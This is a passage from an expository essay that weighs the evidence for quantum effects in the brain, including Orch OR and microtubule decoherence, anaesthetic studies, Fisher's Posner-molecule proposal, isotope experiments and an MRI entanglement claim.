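A direct test would put an object into a superposition of two places, wait longer than ħ/E and then check for interference. The object must be heavy enough to collapse quickly and isolated enough that decoherence does not destroy the interference first. Penrose and colleagues proposed a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, which should collapse after 2 to 13 milliseconds. Hameroff and Penrose also mention a crystal cube 10 micrometres wide, held in two positions a nuclear diameter apart for seconds or minutes.

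Existing experiments each fall short in mass, distance or duration. According to Donadi and colleagues, physicists have separated the two alternatives in a superposition by half a metre, but only for single rubidium atoms, which weigh about 10⁻²⁵ kilograms. Vibrations in diamond have put some 10¹⁶ carbon atoms into a joint superposition, but the atoms moved only about 10⁻¹¹ metres and the superposition lasted about 10⁻¹² seconds.

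If the interference disappeared at the time Penrose predicts, experimenters could check whether decoherence was the cause by cooling the apparatus and removing more of the surrounding gas. Decoherence should then weaken, while gravitational collapse should continue at a rate that depends on the object's mass and the distance between its two positions. Interference that lasted far longer than ħ/E would refute Penrose's formula and remove the physical basis of Orch OR. If collapse occurred at the predicted rate, Hameroff and Penrose would still have to show that superpositions in microtubules last long enough to collapse in this way.

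## Microtubules: how long quantum states last and what anaesthetics show

Orch OR requires superpositions in microtubules to last 25 milliseconds in its original version and 10⁻⁷ seconds in its newer one. Nobody has timed such a superposition, so the dispute has rested mostly on calculations. Supporters also cite experiments on microtubules under ultraviolet light and experiments with drugs that bind to microtubules and seem to make animals harder to anaesthetise.

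### Tegmark's calculation

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark made the best-known estimate of how quickly decoherence would destroy two kinds of superposition in the brain.

One superposition is a neuron that is both firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions move in through its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. In the superposition, each of these ions would be both inside and outside the neuron. Water molecules and other ions constantly collide with them, and a single collision reveals an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres. One ion's superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A collision with any one of the million ions is enough to end the neuron's superposition, so it would last only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

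For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a place where the electrical polarisation of the tubulins reverses direction. Some models allow kinks to travel along a microtubule. Suppose that a kink is in a superposition of two places:

1. The kink carries a charge, so it pulls on a nearby ion with a slightly different force from each place.
2. The ion therefore gains a different momentum in each alternative.
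3. Once the difference exceeds the uncertainty in the ion's own momentum, the ion's two states are distinguishable, and the interference is lost.

Dividing the momentum uncertainty by the difference in force gives the decoherence time:

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s).

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. N is the number of electron charges in the kink, q is the charge of one electron, g is the constant in Coulomb's law of electric force, and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. Tegmark took N to be about 1,000, a to be 26 nanometres and s to be 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule. The result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

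Tegmark estimated that a quantum state in a microtubule lasts about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short microtubule, which is five million times as long. A nerve impulse takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds, and thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second. Wiseman and Eisert consider Tegmark's figure conservative, since he counted only the nearest ion and ignored collisions with water.

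### The reply from Orch OR's supporters

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, a 2002 reply, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree that a neuron cannot stay in a superposition of firing and not firing, but say that Orch OR never required this. The theory requires each tubulin to be in a superposition of two states, in which the atomic nuclei differ in position by only a few femtometres, and does not involve superposed kinks.

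This makes s about ten million times smaller than Tegmark assumed. Because s is in the denominator, that change alone raises the time from 10⁻¹³ to about 10⁻⁶ seconds. Hagan and colleagues also accounted for water weakening electric forces, and replaced the charge of the kink with the dipole moment of tubulin, which measures how far apart its positive and negative charges are. They calculated a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

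They then suggested that a gel of actin, another protein filament, sometimes surrounds bundles of microtubules and orders the nearby water. If this kept ions about ten times further away, they would disturb the superposition less, and it could last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. Ma and Wang misreport the reply's corrected time as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

| Superposition | Calculated by | Decoherence time (seconds) |
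|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Kink in two places on a microtubule | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Tubulin with nuclei femtometres apart | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, shielded by actin gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark did not test Orch OR's own superposition. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a later paper on the dispute, also notes this. But Hagan and colleagues' figure holds only if nothing else in the tubulin moves further than the nuclei. In Orch OR, an electron also moves by about a nanometre, and surrounding ions respond to it. For one electron charge displaced by a nanometre, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of only about 10⁻⁹ seconds, even with the ion distance and the allowance for water that Hagan and colleagues used.

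The number of tubulins also matters. Hagan and colleagues used the dipole moment of a single tubulin, but Orch OR needs at least 2 × 10¹⁰ of them in one entangled state. If disturbing any one of them is enough to destroy the interference, as with the ions in Tegmark's neuron, the coherence time falls from 10⁻⁴ seconds to around 10⁻¹⁴. This is a rough estimate, and some entangled states withstand disturbance better than others. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the spiral arrangement of tubulins might correct quantum errors, but nobody has shown that it does.

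Their best technical objection is that, according to Tegmark's formula, superpositions should last for a shorter time as the brain gets colder, whereas in laboratories cooling usually protects them. The formula gives this result because a warmer ion has a less certain momentum, so a small push makes less difference to it. The objection shows that the formula cannot be right at all temperatures, but not that it is badly wrong at 37 °C.

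### Energy supply and isolation

Tegmark treated the brain's ions and water as in thermal equilibrium. Wiest (2025) calls this equivalent to death in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. Living cells constantly take in energy. A laser produces coherent light at room temperature because a power supply keeps pumping energy into it, and Hagan and colleagues suggest that chemical energy might keep microtubules coherent in a similar way. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed in the 1960s that pumped energy could gather many vibrating molecules into a single coherent motion.

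In 2009, Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and colleagues concluded that a fully coherent state of Fröhlich's kind would need far more energy than living tissue could supply or survive. Wiest objects that they modelled one-dimensional chains of molecules, whereas microtubules are tubes. This objection is a good reason to repeat the calculation for a tube, but it doesn't give us reason to expect the opposite result.

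In a second paper that year, McKemmish, Reimers and colleagues argued that tubulins in a microtubule do not switch quickly and coherently between two shapes. The original Orch OR required this switching, but later versions do not. The researchers also argued that no known physical mechanism would make a revised version workable.

Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp raised a different problem in 2006. Neurons communicate by electrical impulses and by releasing chemicals. Both processes involve thousands of ions or molecules whose interactions with their surroundings destroy superpositions, so neurons can exchange only classical information this way. Tegmark similarly argues that any well-isolated quantum system hidden in the brain would decohere along with the neurons once it influenced them. Orch OR can allow this decoherence at the end of each conscious moment, when the tubulins affect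 firing. But it needs entanglement to spread across many neurons beforehand, which requires some other connection between them.

More recent calculations have not settled the matter. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos, 2025) models the inside of a microtubule as a cavity in which ordered water protects quantum states, and predicts that they last about 10⁻⁶ seconds. That would be long enough for the newer version of Orch OR, although the paper does not adopt its account of consciousness. The prediction depends on the water being as ordered as the model assumes.

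### Microtubules under ultraviolet light

Each tubulin contains eight tryptophans, amino acids that absorb ultraviolet light and then glow faintly. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, used this glow to measure how far absorbed energy travels. They labelled some tubulins with a dye that drains energy from tryptophan. The more dye there was, the sooner the tryptophan stopped glowing, and from this they calculated the distance.

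The energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres in microtubules, a little less than the length of one tubulin, and 4 nanometres in loose tubulin. The usual theory of how energy hops between molecules predicted only about 1.5 nanometres. At 50 micromoles per litre, the anaesthetic etomidate reduced the distance in microtubules to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane reduced it to 5.8. The experiments used purified tubulin from pigs' brains at room temperature, with the drug paclitaxel to hold the microtubules together.

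Roeloffs and Tuszynski (2026), in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, cite this experiment as proof of quantum states that last up to 5 nanoseconds. But Kalra and colleagues measured how long tryptophan keeps its energy, not how long a superposition survives. Energy can pass from one molecule to another without ever being in a superposition of the two. Kalra and colleagues themselves suggest that the energy may simply hop further than expected because some of the amino acids are too close together for the usual formula to apply.

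The effect is also not unique to anaesthetics. Picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, reduced the transfer of energy to the dye too. If a convulsant and two anaesthetics affect this transfer similarly, the change cannot by itself explain unconsciousness.

Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, looked for superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together, faster than one could alone. They measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample gives back as light. These are their results for tryptophan at two wavelengths:

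| Sample | Yield at 280 nm | Yield at 295 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Loose tubulin | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Microtubules | 17.6% | 14.7% |

An excited tryptophan can lose its energy as light or in other ways, mainly as heat. Superradiance would raise the yield by speeding up the emission of light, but slower losses to heat would raise it too. Babcock and colleagues think slower losses are unlikely, because the yield fell when tryptophan was part of loose tubulin. They acknowledge that determining the emission rate requires timing the emitted light, which they did not do.

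Their most dramatic figures come from simulating a centriole, a barrel-shaped structure made of 27 microtubules. Its brightest state would emit light about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan, but the factor fell to about 20 when the simulation included irregularities comparable to thermal energy at room temperature.

### Why this is not the superposition Orch OR needs

Superradiance, even if confirmed, would differ from the superposition in Orch OR. It involves electrons excited by ultraviolet light, and the brightest states in the simulations last only hundreds of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Orch OR needs superpositions that last at least 10⁻⁷ seconds, hundreds of thousands of times as long. The simulations also contain dim states that would take tens of seconds to emit their light, but those times leave out energy lost as heat. By the model's own figures, an excited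 tryptophan would lose its energy as heat in about 0.3 nanoseconds.

Superradiance would not lead to Penrose's kind of collapse in any useful time either. When many tryptophans share one excitation, the nuclei hardly move, so E is close to zero. Light from a solution of microtubules also does not show that tubulins in separate neurons are entangled.

It is also unclear whether the optical effects matter in living cells, which contain no strong source of ultraviolet light. Cells emit extremely faint light, some of it ultraviolet, but Babcock and colleagues say that its connection with tryptophan networks is far from clear. Kalra and colleagues think it unlikely that living things use tubulin to harvest light.

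Bandyopadhyay's group also reports that vibrations in the microtubules of living, cultured neurons are linked to the firing of several cells. If other laboratories confirm this, it will show that microtubules influence neurons in an unexpected way. But resonance alone does not indicate a quantum state, because ordinary objects such as wine glasses also vibrate at particular frequencies.

### The Meyer–Overton correlation

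Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently discovered that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed to make an animal unresponsive. This relationship, called the Meyer–Overton correlation, holds for chemically very different substances over several orders of magnitude. It suggests that anaesthetics act in oily surroundings, through weak physical forces, and do not need to fit a receptor precisely.

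Half an effective dose of isoflurane and half of cyclopropane together work like one full dose. Wiest thinks this points to a single main target, yet isoflurane strongly activates GABA receptors, which inhibit neurons, while cyclopropane has little effect on them. Wiest cites a 2008 review that found no combination of ion channels that could explain such results but did not rule out microtubules. Computer models suggest that anaesthetics bind to oily pockets in tubulin with strengths that match their potency.

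These facts make microtubules a possible target, but many other proteins have oily pockets. In their own computer models, Kalra and colleagues found that etomidate and isoflurane could bind to 16 places on tubulin, but only with weak to moderate strength and no clear preference for any one place. Wiest also accepts that GABA receptors contribute to isoflurane's effect, since mice without working GABA receptors are somewhat resistant to it.

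### Drugs that stabilise microtubules

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, drugs that stabilise microtubules might delay their effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this with epothilone B, a stabilising drug that enters the brain. They repeatedly gave eight male rats the anaesthetic isoflurane and recorded how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, which turns it back onto its feet. After epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). The delay was 1.9 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect, and seven of the eight rats showed a delay. Without eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval was 13 to 43 seconds.

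The people timing the rats did not know when the rats had received epothilone B. However, every session without the drug came before every session with it, which is a weakness because rats can become tolerant of isoflurane. Khan and colleagues multiplied a rise of 2.5 seconds a day by 16 days to estimate that tolerance explained at most 40 seconds of the delay.

Their control data suggest that it could explain more. In four other rats, which never received epothilone B, the time also rose by 69 seconds over about 70 days. After a break, these rats received isoflurane roughly every two and a half days, and their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day. The treated rats' times rose at the same rate after the drug, which would add 72 seconds over 16 days. The four rats were older and heavier, so the comparison is imperfect. It would have been much clearer with a group that received dummy injections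 on the same schedule as the treated rats.

Evidence from another species makes it less likely that tolerance explains the whole effect. According to Ma and Wang, Li and colleagues broadly replicated the effect in mice in 2025, using different drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, an article from the laboratory that did the rat study, calls the mouse results dramatic confirmation. Earlier work on tadpoles had also linked microtubules to the effects of some anaesthetics other than isoflurane.

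The evidence from people is weaker. In 2015, Linganna and colleagues reported on women having surgery for breast cancer, some of whom had received taxanes, chemotherapy drugs that stabilise microtubules. According to Khan and colleagues' summary of the study, the women who had received taxanes had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first cut and needed more opioid painkillers. But their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly from those of the other patients. The patients also differed in their illnesses and in the other drugs they took, and taxanes generally enter the brain poorly.

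### Classical explanations

Suppose that the drugs really do delay anaesthesia. Microtubules have well-known functions that involve no special quantum effect, and the drugs could act through these:

- **Transport.** Microtubules are the tracks along which neurons move proteins and other supplies to their synapses. Stabilising the tracks could change how strongly neurons signal to one another, and so how much anaesthetic it takes to silence them.
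- **Synapses and energy supply.** Isoflurane interferes with proteins that release chemical signals and with mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, describes evidence from mice that isoflurane leaves synapses short of energy and disrupts the recycling of the packets that hold their chemical signals. A drug that made synapses more robust might offset some of this.
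- **Receptors.** Isoflurane acts on GABA receptors and probably on others. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) identifies one that controls the release of calcium inside cells. Changes in microtubules could affect how many receptors reach the right place.
- **Uptake and metabolism.** A drug that altered breathing or blood flow would change how quickly isoflurane reached the brain. Metabolism matters less for isoflurane, which people mostly breathe out unchanged, but chemotherapy could affect how the body breaks down opioids. Taxanes also often damage sensory nerves, which might increase the need for painkillers.

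Khan and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that isoflurane weakens synapses by acting on microtubules. This is a fair objection to one version of the transport explanation, but the two drugs need not act on the same target. Coffee can delay the effect of a sleeping pill even though caffeine and the pill bind to different receptors.

Khan and colleagues accept that classical theories can accommodate their results. They think the results still favour quantum theories, which predicted a role for microtubules, while classical theories made no prediction. The successful prediction is some evidence for quantum theories. But Orch OR's prediction would also have succeeded if anaesthetics merely disturbed microtubules, whether or not the microtubules contained long-lived superpositions.

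### What would separate the two

To show that microtubules have a quantum role in consciousness, researchers would need to

1. detect interference or entanglement among tubulins in living neurons, with a measurement that no classical vibration could imitate
2. show that it lasts at least 10⁻⁷ seconds
3. show that anaesthetics remove it at the doses that cause unconsciousness, in proportion to their potency, while similar molecules that do not anaesthetise leave it intact
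4. disturb it without affecting transport, synapses or receptors, and find that consciousness changes.

Some proposed experiments would cover only part of this. Khan and colleagues suggest shining light into the brains of living animals to see whether signals from microtubules change under anaesthesia. Such a change would support a role for microtubules, but it wouldn't show that the signals are quantum, because anaesthesia could also change a classical vibration. Mavromatos and colleagues propose looking for a spectral line that splits in two when a microtubule exchanges energy with light. Coupled classical pendulums also swing at two separate frequencies, so the splitting alone wouldn't show a quantum effect. Ma and Wang recommend that independent laboratories register their predictions in advance and test several anaesthetics at several doses. They say that only computer models have so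 far shown that anaesthetics suppress light emission from tubulin in line with their potency.

By late 2026 nobody had obtained the result that would distinguish a quantum role from a classical one. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, an October article sympathetic to quantum effects in microtubules, still listed measuring decoherence times directly in intact microtubules as future work. That measurement would not require an anaesthetic or a living animal. If superpositions of the kind Orch OR describes lasted only about 10⁻¹³ seconds even in well-protected microtubules, the theory would fail whatever the drug studies showed.

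## Nuclear spins: isotope experiments and brain scans

The American physicist Matthew Fisher also thinks the brain might use long-lived quantum states, but he looked for them in the part of its chemistry that the surroundings disturb least. In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), he proposed that the spins of phosphorus nuclei could become entangled, stay entangled for hours and link the firing of separate neurons.

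### Why nuclear spins are better protected

Ions and proteins in a superposition of two positions decohere quickly because of their electric charge, but flipping a nuclear spin moves no charge. It only reverses the nucleus's magnetic moment, which in phosphorus is more than a thousand times weaker than an electron's.

The amount of spin also determines which fields affect a nucleus. Nuclei with spin 0 are not magnetic. Nuclei with spin 1/2 respond only to magnetic fields, while those with higher spins also respond to uneven electric fields, which are strong inside molecules. Fisher found that, among the common elements of living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus have nuclei with spin 1/2.

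In water, a phosphate ion (one phosphorus atom and four oxygens) usually has a hydrogen attached, whose magnetism limits the coherence of the phosphorus spin to about a second. Fisher suggested that calcium could take hydrogen's place in a Posner molecule, Ca₉(PO₄)₆. This is a cluster about a nanometre wide, with calcium at the corners and centre of a rough cube and a phosphate on each face. Nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have spin 0. Hydrogen in the surrounding water would still disturb the phosphorus at a rate of about 10³ per second, but the cluster tumbles about 10¹¹ times per second, so most of the disturbances cancel out. Fisher estimated the coherence time as

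10¹¹ / (10³)² = 10⁵ seconds,

or about a day. He and his colleagues later raised this to 21 days.

### Fisher's proposal

1. The enzyme pyrophosphatase splits pyrophosphate, which is two phosphates joined together. The two phosphorus spins leave in the entangled state (|↑↓> − |↓↑>)/√2, called a singlet. Whichever direction an experimenter measures them along, they come out opposite.
2. The two phosphates end up in different Posner molecules, which are then entangled as well.
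3. Neurons take in the Posner molecules when they recycle the packets that release glutamate, a chemical signal.
4. Inside a neuron, two Posner molecules may bind. Whether they can do so depends on their spins.
5. A bound pair stops tumbling and dissolves more easily, releasing 18 calcium ions. The calcium makes the neuron release more glutamate, so the next neuron is more likely to fire.
6. If the Posner molecules in one neuron are entangled with those in another, the two binding reactions are correlated, and so is the firing.

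The first step relies on a rule that the joint state of two phosphorus nuclei must change sign when they swap places. In Fisher's simplified model, pyrophosphate has to turn inside the enzyme before it can split, and it can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. Because of the rule, the amplitudes for the two directions add if the spins are in a singlet and cancel if they are in one of the other three joint states (triplets), so pyrophosphate can turn and split only if its spins are in a singlet.

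The correlation in the last step would only make the two neurons' reactions coincide more or less often than chance. It would not let one neuron signal the other. It also need not be evidence of entanglement, because Fisher's formula for the simplest case contains only squared amplitudes, and molecules matched in advance, like the two gloves of a pair, would give the same result. This weakens a test he suggests, which is to divide a solution of Posner molecules between two containers and look for matching bursts of calcium.

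Fisher counts any influence of entangled spins on how neurons signal as "quantum cognition". *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) objects that such an influence might change reaction rates in an otherwise classical brain but would hardly amount to quantum computing.

### Objections from chemistry

Whether free Posner molecules exist in the brain is uncertain. *Posner molecules* (Swift, Fisher and Van de Walle, 2017) says that researchers have observed them floating freely in laboratory solutions, but others consider the evidence ambiguous.

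*Posner qubits* (Player and Hore, 2018) challenged Fisher's estimate of the coherence time. Fisher had considered hydrogen outside the cluster, but the six phosphorus nuclei inside it disturb one another more. Including this effect gave an upper limit of 37 minutes in pure water at body temperature, though Player and Hore think a few seconds is more likely in practice. The disturbances cancel less well when the cluster tumbles more slowly, as it does when stuck to a protein or another Posner molecule. Dissolved oxygen, which is strongly magnetic, can also shorten the coherence time, and the cluster may swap an entangled phosphate for an unentangled one from outside.

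They also found that the interactions among the nuclei scramble the original pairing even without decoherence. In their calculation, the two spins stay entangled only while the probability of finding them in a singlet is above 1/2. This probability starts at 1, falls within a second to 1/4 (the value for two unrelated spins), and only occasionally rises above 1/2 again. Entanglement among larger groups of the spins might survive, but it would matter only if a chemical reaction were sensitive to it.

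These calculations assumed a symmetrical cluster. In *The Biological Qubit*, Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues (2022) simulated 102 possible structures, most of them less symmetrical, and included decoherence. In 95 per cent of the structures, the entanglement between two Posner molecules was gone within a second. The lack of symmetry is a problem for Fisher even if the entanglement lasts longer, because the link between spin and binding in step 4 depends on the cluster looking the same after a third of a turn.

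Agarwal and colleagues add that a Posner molecule would take about 14 hours to drift one centimetre along a nerve fibre. By the same calculation, it would cross 10 micrometres, about the size of a cell, in a twentieth of a second. The short lifetime is therefore stronger evidence against entanglement between distant neurons than between neighbouring ones.

They suggest a smaller cluster, Ca₆(PO₄)₄, as a replacement. It has only four phosphorus nuclei, and in their simulations it stayed entangled for hundreds of seconds or more. But nobody appears to have observed this cluster, and Fisher's account of binding was designed for the larger one.

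All these lifetimes depend on how strongly the nuclei interact, which researchers have had to calculate. In *Entanglement and coherence in pure and doped Posner molecules*, Adams, Sinayskiy and colleagues (2023) note that the interactions measured in ATP, the cell's energy carrier and a source of pyrophosphate, are about a hundred times stronger than some of the values calculated for Posner molecules. Stronger interactions increased the entanglement in their simulations. Gassab and colleagues also found, in a simplified model, that the tetrahedral shape of phosphate helps preserve entanglement.

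Step 4 may now be the weakest part of the proposal. In *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition*, Adams and Petruccione (2025) say that the proposal lacks a convincing way for nuclear spins to affect the rest of the cell. They suggest that the nuclei might pass their state to an electron, whose spin is known to influence chemical reactions. This would require an unpaired electron near the phosphorus, which the original proposal does not include. They also say that experiments have not yet confirmed long-lived coherence or useful entanglement. Even so, *Psychedelics and the quantum brain* extended the hypothesis to psychedelic drugs in 2026.

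### Isotope experiments in animals

Isotopes of an element have almost the same chemistry but different masses, and often different nuclear spins. If nuclear spins matter to the brain, replacing one isotope with another might change an animal's behaviour.

Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Fisher suggested that two lithium ions could replace the calcium at the centre of a Posner molecule and disturb the phosphorus spins. Lithium-7, with spin 3/2, stays coherent in water for about 10 seconds, and lithium-6 for up to 5 minutes, so the two should disturb phosphorus differently. He cited a 1986 study of rats fed one isotope or the other over a long period, in which lithium-6 made the mothers more alert than usual and lithium-7 made them less alert. In 2020 Aaron Ettenberg, Fisher and others gave lithium to rats that ketamine had made hyperactive, a common animal model of mania.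 The two isotopes again had different effects.

Simulations by Adams and colleagues cast doubt on Posner molecules as the explanation for this difference. With either isotope, almost no coherence and no entanglement remained between the phosphorus nuclei, so the isotopes had little to affect differently. However, they found that lithium-7, which precesses (turns in a magnetic field) at nearly the same rate as phosphorus, could disturb phosphorus's spin within seconds, whereas lithium-6 would take at least 100,000 times as long. This contrast might matter if binding depended on the spins but not on their entanglement.

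The second positive result concerns xenon, a gas that works as an anaesthetic although it hardly reacts with anything. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues reported that xenon isotopes with nuclear spin, such as xenon-129, were weaker anaesthetics in mice than isotopes without it, such as xenon-132.

Ma and Wang describe a 2020 study in which Chen and colleagues found no difference between the effects of two calcium isotopes. Chen's team injected a calcium-binding substance into a fluid-filled cavity in the brains of anaesthetised mice, which deepened the anaesthesia. Adding calcium reversed the effect, and calcium-43 worked about as well as calcium-40. If wakefulness depended on entangled Posner molecules, calcium-43 should have worked less well, because its spin of 7/2 would disturb the phosphorus.

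Chen and colleagues called this a refutation, which overstates the result. The injected calcium may not have entered many Posner molecules, and a small difference can exist without reaching statistical significance. Fisher had suggested feeding animals calcium-43 over a long period, which would give it more time to replace the ordinary isotope. Still, this was the most direct of the animal tests, since calcium is a main ingredient of the cluster, and the result was evidence against Fisher's proposal.

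### Three explanations of the positive results

A radical is a molecule with an unpaired electron. Two radicals can form together with their electron spins in a singlet state, and the pair then switches back and forth between singlet and triplet states. Nearby nuclear spins affect the switching, and the two states can lead to different chemical products. An isotope with nuclear spin can therefore change how much of each product forms. Many researchers think birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through such a reaction. The process takes only microseconds and does not require entanglement across neurons.

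Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon (2022), in *Radical pairs may play a role in microtubule reorganization*, cite radical-pair models of both the lithium and the xenon results. Their own model concerns an experiment in which about 95 per cent of tubulin assembled into microtubules in the Earth's magnetic field, but only 64 per cent when the field was blocked. The model gets the direction of this change right, but they chose some of its reaction rates to fit such findings. A better test would be to check its prediction that zinc-67, the only stable zinc isotope with nuclear spin, makes microtubules denser.

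| Explanation | How the isotopes would differ | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Posner entanglement | Their spins disturb entangled phosphorus nuclei to different degrees | The entanglement is probably too brief, and inert xenon has no obvious way to affect it |
| Radical pairs | Their spins change the products of a reaction | Nobody has shown that the required radicals form next to lithium or xenon in the brain |
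| Ordinary pharmacology or mass | They move, bind or react at slightly different rates | The mass difference is small for xenon |

Mass is a more plausible explanation for lithium than for xenon, since lithium-7 is about 17 per cent heavier than lithium-6, while xenon-132 is only 2 per cent heavier than xenon-129. Lithium isotopes also affect the formation of calcium phosphate in the test tube. Adams and Petruccione take a 2025 experiment on this as support for Fisher. But Ma and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which the difference was attributed to zero-point energy, the vibrational energy that atoms keep even in their lowest state. This energy depends on the atoms' mass. If that explanation is right, the difference is a quantum effect only in the trivial sense.

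Xenon is well suited to separating the effects of mass and spin. Xenon-128, 130 and 132 have no nuclear spin, while xenon-129 and 131 do. Potency should change steadily from 128 to 132 if mass matters, but rise and fall from one isotope to the next if spin does. Researchers could then test the radical-pair model, which predicts that varying the magnetic field around the animals would change xenon's potency. For now, radical pairs explain the xenon result better than Posner molecules do, and the lithium results could have any of several causes.

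### The brain-scan claim

In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez claimed to have found signs of entanglement in the brain with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which detects the spins of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. They borrowed their reasoning from proposed tests of whether gravity is a quantum force:

1. If something entangles two quantum systems that do not interact directly, it cannot itself be classical.
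2. A scan that suppresses the ordinary MRI signals will leave a signal only if hydrogen spins are entangled.
3. Such a scan showed a signal in awake people, in time with the heartbeat.
4. So some non-classical process in the brain entangles the spins.

The second premise is the doubtful one. The signal resembled zero-quantum coherence, in which two spins flip in opposite directions, but spins can have this coherence without being entangled. In a typical 3-tesla scanner, out of every million hydrogen nuclei, only about ten more point with the field than against it. The chance of finding a given pair in a singlet is therefore very close to 1/4, far below the 1/2 that entanglement requires in Player and Hore's calculation. Kerskens and López-Pérez would have to show that the spins they detected were very different from those in ordinary water.

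Warren, who had studied such coherences in liquids, argued that classical effects could explain the signal. Each heartbeat makes the brain pulsate and moves fluid through it, and the combined magnetism of many distant nuclei can produce similar coherences. Small changes to the scan could also create or remove the signal. In a 2023 reply, Kerskens and López-Pérez defended their controls and called for other centres to check the result. When Ma and Wang reviewed the dispute in April 2026, no independent group had published a replication.

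The original work also suggests that the signal weakens when people lose consciousness and that related measures are associated with better working memory. But sleep, anaesthesia and ageing also change circulation, and ageing affects memory as well. Running the same scan on a container of fluid that pulses like a brain would show whether movement alone can produce the signal. Even a confirmed signal would not directly support Fisher's proposal, which concerns phosphorus, because the signal comes from hydrogen in water.

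### From an isotope effect to consciousness

If several laboratories confirmed the xenon result and found that the anaesthetic's potency depends on nuclear spin rather than mass, they would show that spin affects some reaction on which anaesthesia depends. That would be an important discovery about the brain. To reach Fisher's conclusion, researchers would also have to find entangled phosphorus nuclei in separate neurons and show that destroying the entanglement changes how those neurons fire together.

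An isotope effect would not by itself show that consciousness consists of nuclear spins. Lack of oxygen makes people unconscious, but no one concludes that experience is made of oxygen. Nuclear spin might likewise be one of many conditions that affect whether neurons work normally. Experimenters also judge anaesthesia in mice by how the animals respond, so what they observe directly is an effect on behaviour. Dennett could accept this effect as a new detail of how the brain controls behaviour, and it would not help solve the hard problem.

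## Whether quantum chance reaches neurons

Orch OR and Fisher's proposal both require delicate quantum states to last in the brain, but quantum chance could affect a brain without such lasting states. A Geiger counter turns the decay of a single atom into an audible click, although no superposition survives in the loudspeaker. For quantum chance to change what a person does, the brain would need to amplify it in a similar way, with a chance event in one molecule changing something larger, and so on up to the person's behavior.

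### From an ion channel to a nerve impulse

A neuron's membrane contains ion channels, proteins that open and close at unpredictable moments and let charged atoms through. In a large neuron, one channel makes little difference. If 10,000 channels each have a 10 per cent chance of being open, about 1,000 will be open at any time, give or take 30. Thin nerve fibres have far fewer channels, and each one affects the voltage more. Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated in 2005 that in fibres thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre, single channels would often set off impulses that no signal had caused. Hardly any nerve fibres are thinner than this, perhaps because thinner ones would be too noisy to use.

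The next step is noisier. When an impulse reaches a synapse, calcium flows in and may cause a vesicle, a packet of chemical transmitter, to release its contents towards the next neuron, but often none is released. In recordings from the rat hippocampus, the probability of release at a single synapse ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.9, and was well under one half at most synapses. Physiologists call the packets "quanta" because their size is constant. *Quantum theory of mass potentials* recounts that Bernard Katz and colleagues discovered this in the early 1950s. Each packet holds thousands of molecules, so the name is not evidence of quantum mechanics.

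Whether this noise changes the next neuron's behaviour depends on how close that neuron is to its threshold. Suppose impulses reach 100 synapses together, each with a release probability of 0.25. On average 25 will release transmitter, give or take about 4. A neuron that needs 15 releases to fire will do so about 99 per cent of the time, but one that needs 25 will fire 54 per cent of the time.

Neurons can also be very reliable once the input reaches them. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski bypassed the synapses by injecting current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the impulses varied from trial to trial. When it fluctuated, more like the input neurons normally receive, the same neuron repeated its impulses to within a millisecond. Most of the unpredictability in a working brain therefore probably comes from the synapses and the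 network, not from the mechanism that generates impulses.

### From one impulse to a network

In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra impulse from a neuron in the cortex of a living, anaesthetised rat causes about 28 extra impulses among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had a similar effect, the disturbance would spread quickly. Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman had found a similar spread in a 2008 computer model with a million neurons, where adding one impulse changed the firing pattern throughout the model within half a second.

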